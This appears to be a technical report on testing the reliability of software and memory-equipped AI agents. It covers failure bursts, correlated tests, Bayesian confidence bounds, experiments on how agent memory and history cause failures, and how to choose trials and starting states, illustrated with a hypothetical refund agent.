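A tester who has seen some failures can check whether failures come in bursts by counting how often one directly follows another. If 99 of 10,000 requests fail independently, this should happen about once, since $99^2/10{,}000 \approx 1$. In a typical log from the refund agent, it would happen about 89 times.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill turn this comparison into a statistical test. If the counts of pairs don't fit a model in which runs are independent, they count triples to see whether the run before last also matters, and so on. They applied two versions of the method to three programs and found that in two of them, the outcome of a run depended on one or more earlier runs. Three programs are too few to show how common this is. The method uses only the order of successes and failures, so it can't distinguish carry-over from the effect of related inputs arriving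 together.

Most tests of safety-critical software have to finish without a failure, so a successful test leaves no pairs of failures to count. The test results alone can't show whether failures would have come in bursts, so an assessor has to use other knowledge. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out what happens when the assessor is unsure.

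They use the same two-probability model, but describe it by the overall probability of failure $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that another failure follows a failure. The probability of failure after a success is then

$$a = x \cdot \frac{1-\lambda}{1-x}$$

and the chance of $n$ successes in a row follows from $x$ and $a$ in the same way as the 73% above. If $\lambda = 1$, then $a = 0$ and this chance is $1-x$, however long the test is. In that extreme case every run repeats the outcome of the first, so the tester learns nothing from the second success or the millionth. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 runs on average could pass a test of any length with a probability of almost 0.9999.

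An assessor in this approach starts with beliefs about $x$ and $\lambda$ and updates them as results come in. Salako and Zhao ask the assessor to state only some of these beliefs, then calculate the lowest confidence in the system consistent with those stated. In one example, three imaginary assessors start between 60% and 83% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Each gives a 5% chance that failures tend to follow failures, and another 5% that failures and successes tend to alternate. As successes accumulate, their minimum confidence at first rises almost as it would if runs were independent. It then peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system has not failed.

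This happens because even a very good system, unless it is perfect, will probably fail at some point in a long enough test, while a system with $\lambda = 1$ may never fail during the test. A very long record without failures therefore fits $\lambda = 1$ better, and the least favourable beliefs put the 5% exactly at that value. The chance that successes and failures alternate makes almost no difference, since an alternating system would probably have failed already.

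Salako and Zhao develop the idea in a sequel, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Confidence no longer collapses if the assessor believes that the software may have no faults. An assessor who sees a 70% chance of no faults and a 5% chance that failures tend to follow failures can expect a minimum confidence that rises towards 93% and levels off.

More surprisingly, a record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a clean one. If a system fails once and then works again, $\lambda$ cannot be 1, and a long series of successes afterwards can again raise the assessor's confidence towards certainty. The sequel gives an example in which this happens after very many miles, for self-driving cars that must cause no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles. Each additional failure still adds to the miles needed, and consecutive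 failures add even more.

These are worst-case results, so an engineer can often avoid the collapse by ruling out the worst case. If the shop deletes the refund agent's notes every night, for example, a false note can't cause failures for more than a day, and $\lambda$ must be below 1.

The prediction also depends on whether the assessor is asking about the copy under test or another copy. If $\lambda = 1$ and the tested copy has just succeeded, it will keep succeeding forever, so the assessor's doubts concern only how another copy would start. But the tested copy could still fail if its successes had a different cause. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that were too easy and oracles that missed failures, and in either case the system could do much worse as soon as it enters service.

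### Failed runs, bursts and failed missions

When failures come in bursts, no single count is enough for every decision. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a spacecraft. If the craft loses one photograph each time a run of its software fails, the operator needs the average number of failed runs to predict the lost revenue. If the first failure would destroy the craft, the operator needs to know how long until the next burst begins, and the length of the burst is irrelevant. If the craft can survive a short burst, both the frequency and the length of bursts matter.

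The same three counts apply to the refund agent. Here, a mission is a period the agent has to get through, such as a week of 1,000 requests.

| What to count | Result for the refund agent | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | About ten per 1,010 requests | How much money to set aside for customers who did not get the right refund |
| Bursts | About one per 1,010 requests, or one every five days | How often an engineer will have to look for a cause |
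| Failed missions | Depends on how many failures the shop can tolerate | Whether to leave the agent unattended for a week |

The standard methods can work for bursts, even though they don't work for individual failures. Strigini and Littlewood note that if bursts begin at random and far apart, their starting times are close to a Poisson process. In the two-probability model, every success is a renewal point, because the next request fails with probability 0.001 whatever happened earlier.

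Real agents may not fit this model neatly. Suppose the agent refuses six refunds because of its false note, correctly answers a question about delivery, and then refuses three more. Under this model, the correct answer ends one burst and the next refusal starts another. But the note was there throughout, and it caused all nine refusals. The shop therefore needs a rule for grouping failures into bursts, such as grouping those caused by the same note. This takes more work than counting consecutive failures and requires a record of the agent's state.

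One failed run often does not make the mission fail. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues point out in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that equipment can usually tolerate a short burst of errors from the software that controls it. For example, a boiler takes time to heat up, so one wrong command to a valve may have no effect. They conclude that testers have to define failure by what the software does over successive runs.

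*Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1994) models both the similarity between successive inputs and the way several failures, each harmless alone, can together end a mission. The model estimates the probability of completing a mission of fixed length. It also estimates performability, which measures how much useful work a system completes, allowing for failures.

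A mission can end in ways other than repeated errors. In *Dependability of iterative software* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1995), each run can end in success, a benign failure or a catastrophic failure. The model requires only the overall probability of each outcome and the strength of the correlation between runs. Designers can usually get these from testing, but it is difficult and costly to determine how likely each outcome is to follow each of the others.

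The refund agent shows how much the definition of a failed mission matters. Suppose the payment provider suspends the shop after a set number of failed refunds in a row. The table gives the approximate chance that the agent gets through 1,000 requests without a suspension, starting just after a success. In both columns, 0.99% of requests fail in the long run.

| Failures in a row that lead to a suspension | Failures come in bursts | Failures are independent |
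|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 41% | 91% |
| 5 | 52% | Over 99.999% |
| 20 | 88% | Practically 100% |

Assuming independence makes the agent look far worse than it is if a single failure is enough, but better than it is if it takes two or more in a row. A system with independent failures would almost never fail five times in a row at this failure rate, but about two thirds of the refund agent's bursts last at least that long.

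### What to hold fixed in a comparison

Whether bursts are good or bad also depends on what one compares them with. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, conclude that bursts make the average time between failures shorter and more variable, so that assuming independence is optimistic. Their comparison keeps the probability of failure after a success fixed. In the refund example, an independent agent would then fail with probability 0.001 on every request, and would average 1,000 requests from one failure to the next. The agent with bursts averages only

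$$\frac{1}{\theta} = \frac{0.101}{0.001} = 101$$

The independent agent in this comparison is better, since it fails about a tenth as often. If both agents instead fail on the same overall share of requests, both average 101 requests from one failure to the next, and only the variation differs. That average describes the agent with bursts badly, because its next failure comes on the next request in nine cases out of ten and about 1,000 requests later in the tenth.

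Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi also calculate two kinds of performability. The first suits critical missions, where a single failure makes all the work worthless. With the refund agent's numbers, bursts reduce the expected amount of useful work in such a mission by only 0.9%. The whole reduction comes from the chance that the mission begins during a burst. The second kind counts every successful run, and over a long period it depends only on the overall share of failures and the average length of a run. A shop that pays a fixed amount to each customer it fails can therefore ignore bursts when it predicts its total costs over several years.

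They assume that failure is unlikely even after another failure, and say that software without this property would be enormously unreliable. The refund agent is a counterexample. It fails 90% of the time after a failure but still handles 99% of all requests correctly, because it rarely fails after a success. Their formulas don't depend on the assumption, so they work just as well for the refund agent.

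### Agent failures that resemble one another

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who were building an AI tutor for Vietnamese students, reported in *DeepEdu-F* that most of an agent's failures were similar to later ones. They gave the agent 500 tasks from Formula, a benchmark of financial reasoning. The agent kept a playbook of written lessons, which its software updated between tasks. It failed 142 tasks, according to the reference answers.

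The researchers turned the written description and diagnosis of each failure into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two failures as related if their lists had a similarity above 0.8. By this measure, 115 of the 142 failures had at least one related failure later in the run, 73 had at least five, and 17 had at least twenty.

Carry-over could explain this, especially as the agent had a memory that changed between tasks, but so could a recurring weakness. An agent that doesn't understand a certain kind of formula will fail whenever that kind comes up, and the descriptions of these failures will be similar.

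The count of 115 is also almost useless for detecting bursts. If the 142 failures fell into 27 groups, and each failure resembled only the others in its group, every failure except the last in each group would have a later match. The count would then be 142 − 27 = 115, whatever order the failures occurred in. Real similarities are less tidy, so the order could make some difference, but we should expect a high count even if the failures are scattered at random.

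To look for bursts, one could count how often one failure directly followed another. If 142 failures in 500 tasks were independent, this would happen about 40 times. A much higher count would suggest bursts, though these might also come from similar tasks being next to each other. To look for carry-over, one would have to rerun the same tasks, restoring the original playbook before each.

Nguyen and colleagues claim only that related failures recur even though the agent collects lessons between them. Their figures support this, but the measure of similarity is somewhat uncertain. All the descriptions concern mistakes in the same kind of financial task, so some may be similar mainly because they use the same vocabulary.

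Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that earlier tasks affected later ones. Nguyen and colleagues followed an agent that could add lessons to its playbook but never correct or remove them. Over 1,000 training steps on FiNER, another financial benchmark, the playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and fell to 6.85% by the end. Over the same period, the number of answers with no final result that the software could extract rose from 88 to 359.

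The agent's weights didn't change, so the change must have come from the playbook. This is carry-over in the sense that what the agent retained from earlier tasks made it fail later ones. But it doesn't show that earlier failures caused the later ones. The playbook may have contained bad advice, or it may have become too long for the model to use, in which case lessons from successful tasks would have done as much harm as lessons from failures.

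The agent answered all 500 questions at the end with the same playbook, so they also do not count as 500 independent trials of this way of building one. They are enough to show that this playbook was bad, but another training run, with the tasks in a different order, could have produced a much better or worse one. Estimating how often such playbooks go wrong requires counting playbooks, and this experiment followed only one.

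## Experiments on how history causes AI agents to fail

It is still unclear whether the growing playbook in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did harm because its advice was bad or because it was long. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the agent the same questions with a different text of the same length.

For the refund agent, a tester would send "refund order 17" from three starting states. In all three, the shop has already refunded the order, and only the agent's notes differ. The notes could contain "order 17 refunded" in the first state, contain "order 32 returned" (equally long but irrelevant) in the second, and be empty in the third. If the agent refuses to pay again only when its notes record the refund, the missing fact causes the double payment. If the agent behaves differently with the irrelevant note than with empty notes, extra text also affects its behaviour.

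The tester also has to run each case several times, because a single failure may be due to chance and not to the notes.

### The same task, all at once or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) varied the history within a single conversation. They split the instructions for tasks such as writing a function or a database query into pieces. The model received either the whole instruction in one message or one piece per turn from a simulated user. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces.

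Splitting an instruction might lose some of its meaning, so they also sent all the pieces together, as a list in one message. Scores were then about 95% of those for the original instruction, so most of the drop must come from spreading the task over a conversation.

The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Models often guessed a complete solution before they had all the information, then based their later work on that guess.

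In a variation tested on two models, the simulated user ended by repeating every piece of the task in one last message. The models then had the complete task, just as when they received everything at once, but they recovered only part of the lost performance, so the earlier turns were still lowering it. Those turns also made the text longer, and Laban and colleagues did not test whether irrelevant turns of the same length would lower performance as much. All 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may lose less.

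### Taking away one earlier result

In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) control for length. They built LACUNA, a program that generates multi-step tasks and records which earlier results each step needs, so they can hide one result from the model and see what happens.

They start by asking how much a system has to remember. They group equivalent histories together, but by what the agent ought to do in future and not by what it would do. With $N$ groups, the minimum amount of information is

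$$\text{EIR} = \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

EIR stands for execution information requirement. For order 17, the right response to a refund request depends only on whether the shop has already paid it. The 59,049 histories from earlier therefore form two groups instead of three, and the agent needs one bit. If each of 1,000 orders may or may not have been refunded, $N$ is $2^{1000}$ and the agent needs 1,000 bits.

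An agent needs at least this much storage to handle every case correctly, but it can still fail if it keeps the wrong information.

In one LACUNA task, the model alternately receives a four-digit number to store and a request to repeat an earlier one. The test software clears the conversation at every step and shows the model only the last four results, but a request may be for a number from up to eight steps back. When the requested number was missing from those results, Mehrotra and colleagues either added nothing, added an irrelevant number of the same length, or restored the missing one. They ran each version three times on each of four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the accuracy for this task and two others.

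| Task | Nothing added | Irrelevant text of equal length | Missing result restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a stored number | 11.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the larger of earlier results | 64.2% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Add up earlier results, with a memory that discards whatever has gone unused longest | 41.0% | 44.4% | 93.4% |

The first row proves little by itself, since no model can repeat a number it cannot see. The 11.3% is also odd, because a blind guess at a four-digit number would be right once in 10,000 times. In the second row, the model often answers correctly despite a missing result, because the missing number was not the largest. The third row is the most useful for designers. The memory had room for all 16 results that the model might need, but it discarded some of them and kept results that no later step could use.

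Before attributing failures to missing information, Mehrotra and colleagues checked whether each model could do the task when given all the information it needed. GPT-4.1 Mini got only 4% of the sums right under this condition, so they left it out of the analysis of that task to avoid mistaking poor arithmetic for poor memory.

They also traced how errors spread. In one run of 64 additions, the model gave 19 wrong answers because a number was missing, and another 26 by correctly adding numbers that were already wrong. It made no independent arithmetic mistakes. A tester would count 45 wrong answers, but restoring the missing numbers would have prevented all of them.

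LACUNA therefore shows that missing information causes failures, at least in tasks built to depend on that information. It does not show how often agents lose information they need in ordinary work.

### Signs of forgetting in recorded runs

Mehrotra and colleagues analysed 72,562 recorded runs of software agents to study ordinary work. Their tool, VESTIGE, replays a run, links each action to the files the agent read or changed, and marks the files that matter to a known correct solution. It then estimates how much earlier information the agent needed at each point.

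Agents that needed more information failed more often, but harder tasks also tend to need more information. The researchers adjusted for task difficulty and run length in 3,592 runs of an agent called OpenHands. Doubling the peak amount of information then multiplied the odds of failure by 1.016 (95% confidence interval 0.992 to 1.041), which is consistent with no effect.

In 4,987 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, failed runs fell further behind successful ones in rereading a relevant file as more text separated the agent from it. With each doubling of that distance, the ratio of the failed runs' rereading rate to the successful runs' rate, relative to the same ratio for other files, was multiplied by 0.951 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.992). Over the eight doublings from 500 to 128,000 tokens, this relative ratio would fall to $0.951^8 \approx 0.67$ of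 its initial value.

We can't tell from the recorded runs what explains this pattern. Agents may fail because they lose track of things they read long before. But an agent that has misunderstood the bug will also stop opening the right files, and the misunderstanding would then explain both the lack of rereading and the failure. An agent pursuing a different fix would also have less reason to open those files, since VESTIGE defines relevance by one reference solution. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to put the contents of a relevant file back into the conversation in randomly chosen runs, and the contents of an irrelevant file of equal length into others.

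### Lessons from earlier tasks

Between tasks, an agent can keep full records of what it did, or short lessons drawn from those records. A lesson is quicker to read, but the agent may have drawn the wrong one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared several memory designs. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not trained on. They used three models and three simulated settings (household chores, online shopping and school science), and repeated everything three times. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and setting.

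| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, from which it may write fresh lessons for each task and then discard them | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates these results. On average, agents did better with every kind of memory in the table than with none. But they did about four percentage points worse when they kept both lessons and records than when they kept records alone.

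The researchers then changed the last design so that the agent kept its lessons. On household chores, Llama-4-Scout's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell from 96.0% to 92.7%. Both models also did worse at shopping. Keeping the lessons caused these drops, but it is hard to say how, because a kept lesson changes what the agent reads during the test and also how it behaved throughout training, which affects what its records contain.

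A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the lessons' content. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of lessons for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Both lessons in a pair had the same purpose, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. This design is close to the ideal because the requests were the same each time. But with only 30 tasks, the difference between no lessons and incorrect ones is about one task, which could easily be chance. The model solved about five more tasks with correct lessons than without lessons, which is more convincing evidence of an effect but still uncertain.

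Even screened lessons can do harm. When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before an agent stored them, the design that keeps only lessons improved its success at online shopping from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of screened lessons to the design that normally discards lessons lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. These results come from one model in one setting, but they suggest that removing lessons that look wrong is not enough to prevent harm.

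Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suspect that errors can also perpetuate themselves. A wrong lesson leads to wrong actions, the agent records those actions, and it later draws the same wrong lesson from the record. Deleting the original lesson would not break this cycle. To look for evidence, they flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. For each new lesson, they then traced which earlier lessons the agent had been using when it produced the source records. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if those earlier lessons had been flagged. The largest difference in the share flagged was 55 percentage points.

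This is only an association, as they acknowledge. Suppose the agent finds cooling tasks difficult. Both earlier and later lessons about cooling will then be flagged because the tasks fail, even if no error passes from one lesson to the next. The same ambiguity between carry-over and a recurring weakness arises when an agent's failures resemble each other. One could test for reproduction by planting a wrong lesson in some copies of an agent and the correct version in others. After letting each copy work for a while, one would delete the planted lesson and check whether the error comes back in the lessons the agent writes next.

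### Tasks gained and tasks lost

An average can rise even when memory breaks tasks that the agent used to solve. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measured gains and losses separately. They first ran each task three times without memory and took the majority result. Then

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{success with memory} \mid \text{majority failed without})$$

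$$\text{regression} = P(\text{failure with memory} \mid \text{majority succeeded without})$$

They tested their own memory system, WikiTrace, in which every lesson links to the record it came from. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the original record when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed task. For comparison, they gave the same lessons to an agent without the links or those instructions. Both agents used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks.

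When the researchers ran the agent three more times without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it had usually solved without memory before. It failed 6.5% of these tasks with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace, so these failures are not evidence that memory made the agent worse.

So the agent lost fewer previously solved tasks with the lessons than it lost by chance when rerun without them. Without the reruns for comparison, memory would have seemed to break 4.5% to 6.5% of these tasks, when its overall effect was to protect them. Three older memory methods did no better than the reruns, or did worse.

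Memory may still have caused some individual failures. Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures, across all five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its original runs. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for where they diverged. It traced 184 failures to something in memory that the agent had followed, including 70 where the stored item was wrong. In one case, the agent failed after following a rule that a task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The record that the rule came from contradicted it.

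These labels depend on what the agent wrote in its reasoning, which may not reflect the real cause of its actions. Deleting the suspect item and rerunning the task several times would be a better test.

The combination of links and instructions caused WikiTrace's advantage over the plain lessons, since the model, tasks and lessons were the same. In three of the benchmarks, WikiTrace did better even in runs where the agent never opened a record, and the agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs. Being told to doubt a lesson may therefore help by itself. However, the agent chose when to open a record, so the runs where it opened one may have differed in other ways from the runs where it didn't.

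### Where a memory system loses a fact

When an agent wrongly answers a question about the past, its memory system may have failed at any of several steps. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides these steps into summarising a conversation, storing the summary and retrieving it later. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent, "Refund order 23 only if the parcel comes back." The summary might shorten this to "refund order 23". The system might reject the new memory because it seems to contradict an old one. Or it might store the instruction correctly but retrieve a different memory when the customer writes again.

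To find the step that failed, a language model looks at everything in the store and at what the system retrieved:

- If no trace of the fact is in the store, it records a storage failure.
- If the fact is there but an essential detail has gone, it records a summarising failure.
- If the fact is intact but did not come back, it records a retrieval failure.
- If the right memory came back and the answer was still wrong, the fault lies with the model that answered, and not with the memory.

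The researchers checked 100 examples and found that the labels agreed with human labels in 98.4% of cases. If the summary garbles a fact and the system then stores nothing, an observer who sees only the final store cannot tell which step failed, so the method counts this as a storage failure by convention.

Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems on five sets of invented facts. None was best at everything. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of connected items, did well on questions that required following causes and effects, but badly on questions that needed several compatible facts, such as all the kinds of hat a user likes to wear. Mem0, which stores facts separately, showed the opposite pattern. Retrieving more memories or using a stronger model helped little and sometimes made results worse.

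Because the facts are invented, an agent can only know them from its history. But each question in the benchmark follows only one history, so the benchmark locates failures without comparing histories. Two of its datasets come closer to a comparison. They contain the same people and the same conditional rules, such as that a man draws maps only after a negotiation, but each rule is in a single sentence in one dataset and spread over three non-adjacent sentences in the other.

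Garg and colleagues attribute any difference in scores to this spreading, but the harder texts are also longer, averaging 189 tokens against 130, and a different model wrote them. The correct answers also differ, so an agent that always answered "no" would score 68% on the easier set and 51% on the harder one. A fairer comparison would use the same sentences and questions and change only the order of the sentences.

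### Changing the query or the memory

Fuzzing finds bugs by automatically generating many varied inputs. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang et al., 2026) applies it to agents with memory. The paper's tool, U-Fuzz, starts with a saved copy of an agent's memory and a query, and changes one of the two. It then runs the original and changed versions from separate copies and checks whether the agent's behaviour changed as it should.

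| What U-Fuzz changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The wording of the query | The answer stays the same |
| The person, detail or period that the query asks about | The answer fits the new query |
| The query, so that it asks for something never stored | The agent gives no factual answer |
| The stored fact, by updating it | The agent uses the new value |
| The stored fact, by deleting it | The agent stops using it |
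| Some other stored fact | The answer stays the same |

The experiments in the last three rows keep the query fixed while changing the memory, as a convincing experiment must. The last row also tests a requirement that only two or more histories together can violate. For the refund agent, U-Fuzz might delete the note about order 17, or change a note about order 32 and check that the agent still refuses to refund order 17 again.

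In 8,000 test runs based on a collection of long conversations, U-Fuzz found an average of 45 distinct failures in Mem0, 54 in MemOS, 62 in Graphiti and 73 in A-Mem. Random changes found between 13 and 22. Mem0 had answered 99.6% of requests correctly in LACUNA's task of repeating stored numbers, so a system can score well on a fixed test and still have many failures elsewhere.

U-Fuzz can show that a system has failures of a certain kind and give the developer an example to reproduce. Dividing 45 by 8,000 would not give a failure rate, because U-Fuzz counts each distinct failure once and deliberately looks for unusual behaviour that real users might rarely trigger. The number of failures it finds also depends on how long it runs.

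Some of the failures U-Fuzz reports would also count only as errors under this report's definitions. After an update, U-Fuzz reports a failure if the memory system ranks the old value above the new one, even if the agent then answers correctly. A developer may want to fix that ranking before it causes a wrong answer, but the user has not yet received one.

Changing queries uncovered more failures than changing memories in three of the four systems. Graphiti was the exception, with about 51 failures from changed memories and 40 from changed queries. Meng and colleagues think this is because updates and deletions alter the network in which Graphiti stores its facts. Most people who try out an agent by hand change only the query, so they would miss many of the failures in a system like Graphiti.

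They also tried U-Fuzz on two of the systems while hiding which memories each had retrieved, information that customers testing someone else's product often can't see. U-Fuzz still found failures from the answers alone, but it could no longer determine whether the system had retrieved the wrong memory or the model had misused the right one.

### Two months with one coding agent

In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) describes the memory of a single coding agent in daily use. The agent, Claude Code, had worked on the same 633,000-line research program since January 2026. From 2 July to 30 August, Helwig logged every run of the memory software's hooks, which are small programs that start automatically at set moments, such as the beginning of a session. Of 78,933 runs, 85 failed.

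That is about one failure in 929 runs, but this average does not describe any part of the two months. Twenty-one failures happened on the first day, 20 of them because the software could not read certain characters on Windows. Another 63 happened by 21 July, and only one after that. Helwig fixed the causes of nearly all the failures. Four stopped for no known reason, which he attributes to luck.

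The log also measures only part of the agent's reliability, because a hook can run perfectly and still supply a wrong or useless memory, and the agent can ignore a good one. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed in three sessions in a row, although it had the design documents in its context each time. It had the information it needed and did not use it, whereas in LACUNA's simplest task, restoring missing information repaired every error.

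A single deployment can show that a type of failure happens in real work, and it can reveal causes that nobody thought to test for. Helwig's 580 automated tests missed two faults that slowed the agent down badly, because both appeared only with a live server. But one deployment can't show how often such failures occur elsewhere, or that the memory helped. Helwig never ran the project without the memory for a comparable period, and the models, the tools and his own skill all changed during those months. He and the agent also built the system they were assessing.

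Helwig has published a plan for a better test. For 14 days, the software will stop showing the agent reminders about existing components, but will record each reminder it would have shown. Helwig and the agent will then separately judge how often the agent started to rebuild something that already existed, and compare this with the previous 14 days. The work might still differ between the two periods. Switching the reminders on or off at random for each session would deal with that, but a duplicate component built in one session would still be there in the next, so mistakes made without reminders would carry over into sessions with them.

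### Causes, correlations and benefits

The evidence is strongest for missing information and weakest for errors that reproduce themselves:

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail when a needed result is missing | Experiment that controls for length | The tasks are artificial |
| Models do worse when a task arrives in pieces | Experiment | Length may explain part of the effect |
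| Keeping lessons can lower success | Experiment | The mechanism is unclear |
| Linking lessons to records, with instructions to check them, prevents failures | Experiment | The links and the instructions were not tested separately |
| Wrong lessons make agents fail | Small experiment, and a language model's reading of failed runs | Too few tasks |
| Agents fail because they stop rereading relevant files | Correlation | A misunderstanding could cause both |
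| Wrong lessons give rise to new wrong lessons | Correlation | Difficult tasks could explain both |

Memory helps more with some kinds of work than others. With WikiTrace, an agent's success at crafting new items in a simulated version of Minecraft rose from 56.3% to 81.3%. The same agent handled requests from simulated customers of an online shop, which is much closer to the refund agent's job. It succeeded 86.8% of the time without memory and 88.2% with WikiTrace, a difference well within the variation between runs. With each of the other four memory methods, it did slightly worse than without memory.

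A shop's agent may still need memory despite the results of that comparison. The methods compared supply general lessons about handling requests, and a capable model may already have learned most of them. But no model can infer from general knowledge whether order 17 has been refunded.

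## Choosing trials and starting states for agent tests

A shop that needs its agent to remember past refunds has to test the agent with its memory in place. The tester then has to decide how long each trial lasts and what the agent remembers at the start.

Suppose a small shop runs its own copy of the refund agent. The agent handles 200 tasks in 30 days, and each task takes five turns. The shop clears the conversation every night. Every 30 days, it also settles all open orders and resets all the data the agent has stored, so each 30-day deployment starts fresh and can serve as one trial.

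### Turn, task, session or deployment

The tester could also choose a shorter trial:

| Trial | What it can reveal | What it misses | Turns in 299 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | A wrong reply to one message in a given state | How often the agent gets into that state | 299 |
| Task | The agent forgetting a customer's answer two turns later | Effects of earlier tasks | 1,495 |
| Session (one day) | One customer's details turning up in the next customer's refund | Notes that cause a failure days later | About 10,000 |
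| Deployment (30 days) | Notes that go missing, pile up or contradict each other over weeks | Problems that take more than 30 days to develop | 299,000 |

Testing single turns takes a thousandth as many turns as testing the same number of 1,000-turn deployments, but it supports a much weaker claim. An agent that fails independently on 1% of turns completes a 1,000-turn deployment without a failure about once in 23,000 attempts. A tester could show from single turns that fewer than 1% of deployments contain a failure only if the turns were independent, and would need about 298,000 of them, almost exactly the number in 299 deployments.

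Strigini and Littlewood make the same point about conventional software. Dividing a test into short or long runs hardly changes the total running time needed to support a given claim, though it does change the work of setting up each run. They advise choosing stretches of execution whose outcomes will be independent of one another in real use, and stating the requirement in the same unit. For a spacecraft, the requirement might be a probability of surviving a whole mission phase.

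For the shop, that unit is the deployment. Short trials still help testers find causes. When a 30-day trial fails, the mistake may be in any of its 1,000 turns, and the tester can narrow the search by rerunning single turns from saved states.

If whole missions are too long to test, Strigini and Littlewood suggest dividing them into phases and combining the results. A tester could run one-week trials for each of the first four weeks of a deployment. But each third-week trial would have to start with the kind of notes an agent would have after two weeks of work.

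### Restarting every time or sampling from a long run

A tester can restart the software and the program that generates its inputs before every trial. Strigini and Littlewood consider this the least problematic basis for a reliability prediction, where it is practical. The tester can instead start both once, leave them running for a long time and treat natural units within the run, such as transactions, as trials. For much software, this is the only practical way to get realistic internal values in a realistic order.

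Their example is a telephone switch, which keeps track of calls in progress, billing records and the condition of every line. Setting up a realistic state by hand before each trial could take a long time. The best method may be to run the switch under load for a while and let the calls create that state. The tester can then sample calls that are far apart in the run, because most effects of one call on later ones are short-lived.

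An agent's notes can last much longer than the effects of a phone call. If the agent writes a false note on day 2, tasks on day 5 and day 25 may both fail because of it, so choosing tasks that are far apart in the same deployment does not make them independent.

Strigini and Littlewood also describe software whose failure rate is constant within a mission but high in some missions and low in others, for reasons nobody knows. A few long runs may then all come from the same kind of mission. Suppose a bad note on the first day makes the agent fail on 30% of its tasks in 5% of the small shop's deployments, and it never fails in the rest. It then fails on 1.5% of tasks overall. A tester who takes 299 tasks from two deployments has at least a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and may conclude that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of tasks.

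The tester therefore needs many separate deployments. They could start 299 copies of the agent, let each work for a random number of days and grade only its next few tasks. This saves money only if grading is expensive, because each copy must still do the earlier tasks to create its notes.

### Where the starting state comes from

The simplest starting state is an empty memory. It represents the first task after a reset, which is one task in 200 for the small shop.

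Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that if the probability of failure changes during a mission, a tester must put the system in a random state that could arise at each moment of interest and then give it random inputs. Suppose the small shop's agent fails on 0.1% of tasks on day 1, and this share rises evenly to 3% on day 30. The average is 1.55%, but tests with an empty memory will measure 0.1%. A tester who picks a day at random for each test, and gives the agent a memory of that age, will get the right average.

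Replaying a log from a real deployment gives an agent a realistic past, as long as it behaves much like the agent that produced the log. There may also be too few logs. Strigini and Littlewood mention a plant whose safety system had to act ten times in its whole history. They would still run those ten cases, because the artificial ones might be missing something. If a shop switches off every agent that has a bad first week, its logs may also be unrepresentative, because all the long ones come from agents that began well.

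Writing the memory directly is quicker, but the tester has to make its parts consistent. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a hospital program whose patients are 45% male and 10% pregnant. A tester who chooses sex and pregnancy independently will make 4.5% of the test patients pregnant men. Similarly, a tester who generates an agent's notes and a shop's orders independently may produce notes about returned parcels that the shop never sent. Invented notes may also be clearer than the agent's own, and they contain only the mistakes that somebody thought to include.

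Ageing by simulated use avoids this. The agent serves simulated customers for some days, so how well its notes match the simulated account depends on its own work. The result also depends on how realistic the customers are and how the clock is run. At one minute per task, 200 tasks take 200 minutes, so a tester might run a simulated clock 216 times faster than real time to fit 30 days into that period. But the refund agent gives up on its note if the payment service takes more than ten seconds to confirm. Ten seconds on that clock last less than a twentieth of a real second, so nearly every note would go missing. The tester should instead skip the idle hours between tasks and leave the timing within each task alone.

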